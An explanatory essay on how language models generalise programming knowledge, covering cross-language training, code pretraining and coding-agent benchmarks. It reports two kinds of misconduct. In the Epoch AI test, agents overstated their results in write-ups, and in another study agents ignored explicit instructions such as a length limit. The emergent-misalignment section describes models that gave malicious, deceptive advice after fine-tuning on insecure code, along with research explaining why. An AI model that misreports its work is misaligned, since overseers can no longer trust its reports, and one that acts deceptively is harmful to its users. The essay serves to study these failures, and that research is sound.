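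The errors show that the model had learned more of each language's syntax and built-in functions. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the faults in OCaml programs the model wrote before and after training. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with faulty logic rose from 18% to 25%, probably because Claude could identify logic problems more easily once the simpler mistakes were gone. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found the same pattern in the other four languages.

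Such training therefore seems to improve a model's command of a language more than its grasp of algorithms. That would help explain why practice in Python improved performance in Go so little in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It also supports the expression-gap view, since the 0% in Fortran greatly understated what the model could do after practice. But Qwen had very probably seen Fortran in pretraining, and the experiment did not test whether practice in Fortran helped in OCaml. The researchers report only that it did not make the model worse in other languages.

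These results also raise doubts about one conclusion from PyLang. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen 8B's score by only 2.9 points, from 38.6% to 41.5%. They explain that the method can only reinforce correct programs the model already writes, and that the model writes too few in PyLang. Yet a smaller model improved in Fortran even though it started from a success rate below one in a thousand. The PyLang training used about 32,000 attempts (1,000 problems, with eight attempts each in four passes), less than a fifth as many as the Fortran training. More practice might have narrowed the gap considerably.

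### Code in pretraining and tasks outside programming

Training on code might also teach a model something it can use outside programming. This is hard to show by comparing existing models, because those trained on more code usually differ in other ways too. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained their own 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of English web text and GitHub code.

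They varied the mixture in two ways. In one series, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens, of which 0% to 90% were code, so more code meant less English. In the other, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five models on each mixture. They also trained English-only models on as many total tokens as the models in the second series.

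Code helped with tasks that turn a sentence into a formal expression. For example, the model has to convert "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into

```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

The hardest test sentences used familiar structures in new positions. For example, a phrase like "on the bed" was attached to the subject, when the training examples had attached it only to objects. On these sentences, a linear fit shows accuracy rising by 15 to 17 percentage points as the data mixture goes from no code to all code. In a version of the task with more complicated notation, accuracy on such sentences stayed near zero for every mixture.

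Petty and colleagues checked whether training on code helped simply by making models better at closing brackets. They found that code generally did not increase the share of answers with balanced brackets, and they conclude that the models had become better at working out who did what to whom. The exception was the hardest sentences in the second series, where bracket balance improved somewhat. That was one of the cases where code helped most, so better-balanced brackets may explain a small part of the gain.

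Arithmetic improved as well, and the benefit was larger for numbers with more digits. When code replaced English, performance peaked at 40% to 50% code and then usually declined.

However, models trained on more code did worse at answering general knowledge questions, finding the common meaning of related word parts, telling whether an indirect answer means yes or no, and turning active sentences into passive ones. They did worse even when the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English text cannot be the whole explanation.

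The passive task is the most informative of these because it also requires the model to combine familiar parts in new ways. If training on code had taught a general ability to do this, it should have helped here too. It helped only when the answer looked like code, with function names, arguments and brackets. The benefit extended to a task unrelated to programming, but it seems to depend on the form of the output.

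Petty and colleagues also tested the effect on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, after removing those about code. They conclude that code tends to help overall, but their detailed results for multiple-choice tasks in the first series are less clear. Code made the differences between tasks larger (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile of the trends (p = 0.005), but the average trend was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.10). These results are better evidence that code strongly helps some tasks than that it helps most of them. The models are tiny by current standards, although a study the researchers cite reached similar conclusions with models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters.

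### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Fine-tuning on a narrow coding task can change a model's behaviour outside coding. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes that the user did not ask for. According to the summary of their results in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in situations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

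The study had two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes did not misbehave either. Since the code was insecure both here and in the main experiment, this result suggests that the models had picked up something about the assistant's intentions.

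A later experiment did not reproduce this second result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the share of answers that a judge rated as misaligned:

| Training | Runs listed | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0% | 94.3 |
| Insecure code | 6 | 1.75–5.25% | 85.5–88.9 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 4 | 4.5–7.25% | 79.2–85.2 |

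The estimates are too uncertain to show that the teaching version is worse. For four of the six insecure-code runs, the interval around the estimate includes zero, and the intervals for the two kinds of training overlap. The experiment still casts doubt on the idea that a harmless purpose reliably prevents the effect. It also shows that the misbehaviour can be broad but infrequent, since at most about 5% of the answers after ordinary insecure-code training were misaligned.

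The leading explanation is that models already have representations of different characters, or *personas*, from pretraining, and that training on insecure code makes an unpleasant one more active. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for these representations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

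Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on other synthetic data, after reinforcement learning, and in models without any safety training, so insecure code is only one of several causes. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour, which suggests that the models had not lost the capacity for it.

A feature can also become more active just because the model has been writing a lot of code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Changes that both models share cancel out, and the features with the largest remaining differences are treated as candidate causes of the misalignment.

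*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on insecure code also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. If the training only activated a toxic persona, the fine-tuned models should resemble an ordinary model playing a toxic character. Ordinary models' scores for care and fairness dropped when they played such a character, but the scores of most models trained on insecure code stayed high. The activations of the insecure-code models also varied along fewer dimensions than those of the original model or the secure-code control, especially in the last layers. The two explanations can both be true. *Follow the Gradient* mentions a third, that models store many features in overlapping directions, so training one feature also affects others.

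What the experiment shows about general concepts depends on which explanation is right. On the persona account, the model connects a narrow set of examples to a broad concept it already has, roughly "an assistant that harms its users", and then applies that concept elsewhere. This resembles the vantril experiment, in which nine training examples were enough to link a new name to a computation the model already knew. If the effect comes from damage or from overlapping features, the misbehaviour could spread widely without the model having any general concept of harm.

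On either account, the models carry over a way of behaving towards the user. The experiments did not test whether the models had learned a general concept of a security hole that would let them write the same kind of flaw in a programming language that was not in the training examples.

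## Successes and failures in real software work

Most of the experiments so far used short, self-contained programs. Professional programmers mostly change large existing programs, and coding agents now do much of this work. The agents' results show how much a model can do with its knowledge of programming. They are weaker evidence about how the model represents that knowledge, because an agent can also succeed through tools, tests, repeated attempts or similar code it has memorized.

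### How retries and tools produce success

An agent that gets a task right in only 5% of its attempts can still solve it 92% of the time if it has 50 attempts and tests that reliably identify a correct program. If p is the success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Someone who sees only the finished program cannot tell this agent from one that succeeds 92% of the time on the first attempt. But retries cannot fully replace knowledge. If only one attempt in 10,000 worked, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 0.5% of the time.

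The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a harness, also affects how well the model performs. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* describes a harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move in a set of unfamiliar games and hid its older moves as the history grew. Changing these two settings tripled the same model's score.

Harnesses can make a similar difference in programming. *Zero2Repo* (2026) has agents build whole repositories from scratch. On one of its 17 tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored 30.1% in the Codex harness and 96% in OpenCode. On another, it scored 100% in Codex and 83.6% in OpenCode. Some of this could be chance variation between runs, but either way, a single low score doesn't establish a limit of the model's concepts.

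### Proofs, games and new repositories

The most impressive case of breadth is a set of mathematical proofs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's partner was Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying software. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how the project worked:

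1. Claude started from a library's existing fuzz tests, which run the library on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.
2. It turned each test into a mathematical statement. One such statement is that the test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.
3. It wrote a proof about the compiled machine code, and an independent proof checker called Rocq verified it.
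4. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the library and wrote a new proof for the corrected version.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

Such proofs used to take experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude's training data therefore probably didn't include ready-made proofs for most of the 123 libraries. Claude must have worked out much of what particular pieces of code do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only reproduce familiar programs.

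The project provides less evidence of how Claude found the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the agent try again, so mistakes do no harm. The number of finished proofs does not show how many attempts they took. All the proofs concern machine code for one processor family, RISC-V, and cover only single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux. They are evidence of breadth across programs, but not across programming languages.

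Video games are a second case. When a company releases a game, it publishes the machine code and keeps the source code private. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code from the machine code (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, 2026). The same work used to take teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that this work suits agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. In the strictest version, the new source code has to compile to exactly the same machine code as the original game.

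To reconstruct a game, an agent has to infer from the machine code what each function does and express that in another language, because there are too many possible programs to guess the right one. But with an exact comparison, the agent can see how close each attempt came and adjust the code until it matches. Some of these adjustments, such as reordering two statements, need little understanding of the game.

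Other tests confirm that agents are relatively good at this sort of work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models on long tasks, and at least one model solved each task in software and reverse engineering. Scores were much lower in scientific computing, where models averaged 0.30 out of 1.

*Zero2Repo* has the most direct evidence about programming languages. GPT-6 Astra with Codex scored 100% on 15 of the 17 tasks, including both tasks in Go, the only one in C++ and the only one in Zig, a fairly young language for low-level programming. It scored 99.6% and 96.3% on the other two, one in TypeScript and one in C. These differences are smaller than one would expect if models depended on the most common languages. But one or two tasks per language is a very small sample, and each language has different tasks, so *Zero2Repo* cannot show that the agent does the same job equally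 well in Zig and C++.

### Uneven success inside one company

Benchmarks include only tasks that someone has prepared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) instead estimates how often agents finished the tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

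Success varied widely with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's main figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
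| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The pattern seems to fit the surface-form view, since agents did worst on the code that runs OpenAI's models for users, which is private and probably unlike most public code. But the types of task differ in more than familiarity. Monitoring a run mostly means reading logs and noticing problems, while code that serves a model has to be correct, fast, and compatible with many other systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, which suggests that agents found building things harder than explaining them, whatever the subject.

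*MLOps-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning systems in real repositories, found a similar pattern outside OpenAI. Agents again did best at monitoring and had more trouble with serving. The comparison is rough, because "monitoring" in *MLOps-Bench* is a stage of engineering work and may not mean watching a training run. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI's private code is not the only reason its agents scored low on serving.

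The choice of tasks also affects the rates. According to the Russian report, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these internal records with forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolating from benchmark scores gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks with results that a program can judge. His figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Another part of the gap comes from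 how task length is measured, since an expert may need only a tenth of the time taken by the general programmers on whom the benchmark bases its task lengths.

### Most requirements met, few jobs finished

Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built a test from requests that had caused trouble in real coding sessions. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that they started from 37,463 requests in 26,314 sessions and looked for cases where users had to rephrase a request, repeat instructions or undo the agent's changes by hand. Experts then selected 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden criteria for them, an average of 8.5 per task. The researchers checked the modified applications in a browser and reviewed the code.

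| Model | Criteria met, average | Tasks fully completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

The gap between the columns can arise even if models have no separate difficulty putting the parts of a job together. If GPT-6 Astra met each criterion with a probability of 0.699, independently of the others, it would complete a task with 8.5 criteria only about 5% of the time (0.699^8.5). It actually completed 26.4%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks.

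GPT-6 Astra completed 41% of the tasks that involved local changes and 17.9% of those that involved coordinated changes across a repository, which is a better sign of difficulty with whole programs. But the local tasks also included instructions in images, sound or video, so the two groups differ in several ways. The researchers also deliberately chose requests that agents had already handled badly, so the 26.4% does not measure how often agents finish ordinary requests.

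The gap between partial and full success is even larger when agents have to find out what people want. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, which places an agent in a simulated software company. It has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. The requirements for each assignment are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes contradict each other. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change has the intended effect, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

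### Changes that break older code

Software also has to keep working as people add to it. *SWE-CI* (2026) measures this by giving agents an old version of a project to develop towards a later one. According to Journal du Net's *Dette technique*, the test had 100 tasks from 68 established Python projects, with an average of 233 days of human development between the two versions. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cycle, repeated at most 20 times, in which the benchmark runs the later version's tests on the current code, one agent studies the failures and writes requirements, and another changes the code to meet them.

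Claude Opus 4.6 avoided breaking anything that already worked in 76% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in 51%, and GPT-5.2 in 23%. Most of the 18 models that Journal du Net covers stayed below 20%. These figures are probably out of date, because the models date from early 2026 or before and each company's newer models consistently did better than its older ones.

Small differences in how often models break something compound over long tasks. If a task takes all 20 cycles, a model that breaks something in 8% of cycles has only a 19% chance of finishing without damage (0.92^20), compared with 75% for a model that does so in 1.4% of cycles. A model near the bottom of the ranking may therefore still make safe changes more than 90% of the time.

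*SWE-CI* also leaves the cause of the damage uncertain. An agent may misunderstand the code it changes, or it may understand each part well enough but fail to check which other parts depend on it. All the projects were in Python, so the results do not show whether models share abstractions between programming languages.

### Inventing a training method

Repairing a program mostly requires known techniques. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models can find a new one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it let agents run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find a training method that matched a recent human method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did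 better but also did not fully solve the task.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier experiment that examined agents' work more closely. Researchers gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The people who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that these reviewers found impressive, but had quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They responded to criticism by adding caveats, hardly ever changed direction, and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a strict limit on the paper's length.

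A model with a general concept of gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, can use it in a new setting but may still not come up with an idea that nobody in the training data has had. These failures therefore don't prove that the models' concepts are task-bound. The agents' log files point mainly to poor judgement about evidence and effort. The Epoch test is better evidence that success can depend on having seen the solution before. The models that knew the method did better, but they were also newer and probably more capable in other ways.

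### Remembered repositories

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because it consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and the developers' fixes have been online for years. An agent succeeds if its changes pass the tests that came with those fixes. Reworded copies are a risk as well as exact ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with short Python problems.

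Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested what models remember about these projects. They gave a model only the text of a bug report, not the repository, and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, but at most 53% on reports from repositories outside SWE-bench.

The 53% is a useful baseline because bug reports often mention a module or an error message that reveals which file is at fault. The additional 23 points suggest that models remember how the SWE-bench projects are organised, although these well-known projects may also have more predictable file names. Human developers also benefit from knowing the layout of projects they work on, but to the extent that an agent's success depends on this knowledge, it will not carry over to a company's private code.

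OpenAI stopped relying on this benchmark in 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It found that leading models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django 4.1 had introduced that parameter. An agent that was excellent at web programming but did not remember Django's history would probably have failed.

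These findings prove that some answers draw on memory, but they do not measure how much memory raises scores. The obvious remedy is to test models on code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private codebases licensed from companies, with tasks such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. That is low, but there are only ten tasks, so one unusually hard task can change the result considerably. The tasks may also be harder than those in SWE-bench for reasons unrelated to memory, such as rules that only the company's employees know.

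Scores can differ just as much between benchmarks made from similar material. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) combines tasks from several sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 65.4% of those from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but none of those from another set called DeepSWE. This gap is not reliable evidence that the model's abilities are narrow, because the benchmark counts evaluation errors and tasks that never ran as failures, which may account for some of the DeepSWE results.

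### Failures that belong to the test

Contamination inflates models' benchmark scores, while faulty tasks can lower them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken. Some had misleading descriptions, and others left out information the agent needed.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) measured how pass rates changed when researchers repaired Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. One task requires a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. Its average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. For a similar task with Rust and C, it rose from 5% to 66.7%.

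Most of the failures on these two tasks came from the test, though before the repair they would have seemed to be strong evidence that models cannot combine what they know about different languages. Test errors can also favour the agents. In another task, a faulty test had accepted wrong answers, and the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

### Sorting the failures by cause

Agents' failures in real software work have several likely causes, most of which have little to do with how broad a model's abstractions are. The table lists a way to recognise each cause, though a single failure often has more than one.

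| Likely cause | Example | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Requirements scattered among colleagues in SWE-CoWork | The agent succeeds when it gets all the requirements at the start |
| A long task | Many criteria or many cycles of changes | The agent succeeds at each step separately |
| Weak checking | Broken older code in SWE-CI; overstated results in the Epoch test | The agent corrects the mistake when someone points it out |
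| A concept that did not transfer | A model that still adds at `+` after the rules have given it another meaning | The agent keeps using the familiar method on a short task with complete instructions and clear feedback |

Missing information is probably common outside benchmarks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) notes that a user's first message rarely describes the whole task. A developer may accept the agent's plan in the third message, add special cases in the eighth and drop a requirement the next day. An agent that works only from the first message will fail, however general its concepts are. Since good programmers ask questions when a request is unclear, such failures can reveal a weakness in the agent's communication rather than in its concepts.

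Failures on long tasks are harder to classify. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench includes 24 tasks that no model solved, half of which involved checking and repairing existing work. It attributes the difficulty mainly to sustained debugging, since the models did not usually fail at a single last step. Small errors that add up would produce this result, but so would a poor understanding of how the parts of an unfamiliar program affect each other, which would be relevant to the models' abstractions. Giving the agent a correct summary of the program before it starts would help distinguish these two explanations. If the agent then succeeded, that would mean it had previously lacked an understanding of the whole program.

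Weak checking explains why finished work can be unreliable even when a model has the necessary knowledge. TechRadar reports that tasks OpenAI's agents had apparently completed could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. Agents did far better on the proofs and the games, where a program checked every attempt. This contrast fits the expression-gap view, since feedback can remove local errors, but it would also fit a model with many narrow patterns, as long as one of its attempts happened to be right.

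Only the last cause in the table bears directly on whether abstractions are general, and none of the results from real projects clearly isolates it. The clearest examples come from controlled tests with changed rules. Failures in rare languages are less clear, because not knowing the syntax can produce similar failures. Some failures on private code may also have this cause, for instance if an agent calculates a bill the usual way when the company's code follows another rule. To find out, researchers would have to state the company's rule in the prompt and see whether the agent still used the common one.

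A fair test of whether models share abstractions between languages in real work would have to use the same task in each language. Researchers could have people write equivalent versions of a private project in Python and in a less common language such as OCaml, and ask the same agent for the same changes in both, with the same tests and number of attempts. They could then compare the algorithms in the agent's first attempts, before test feedback could correct them.
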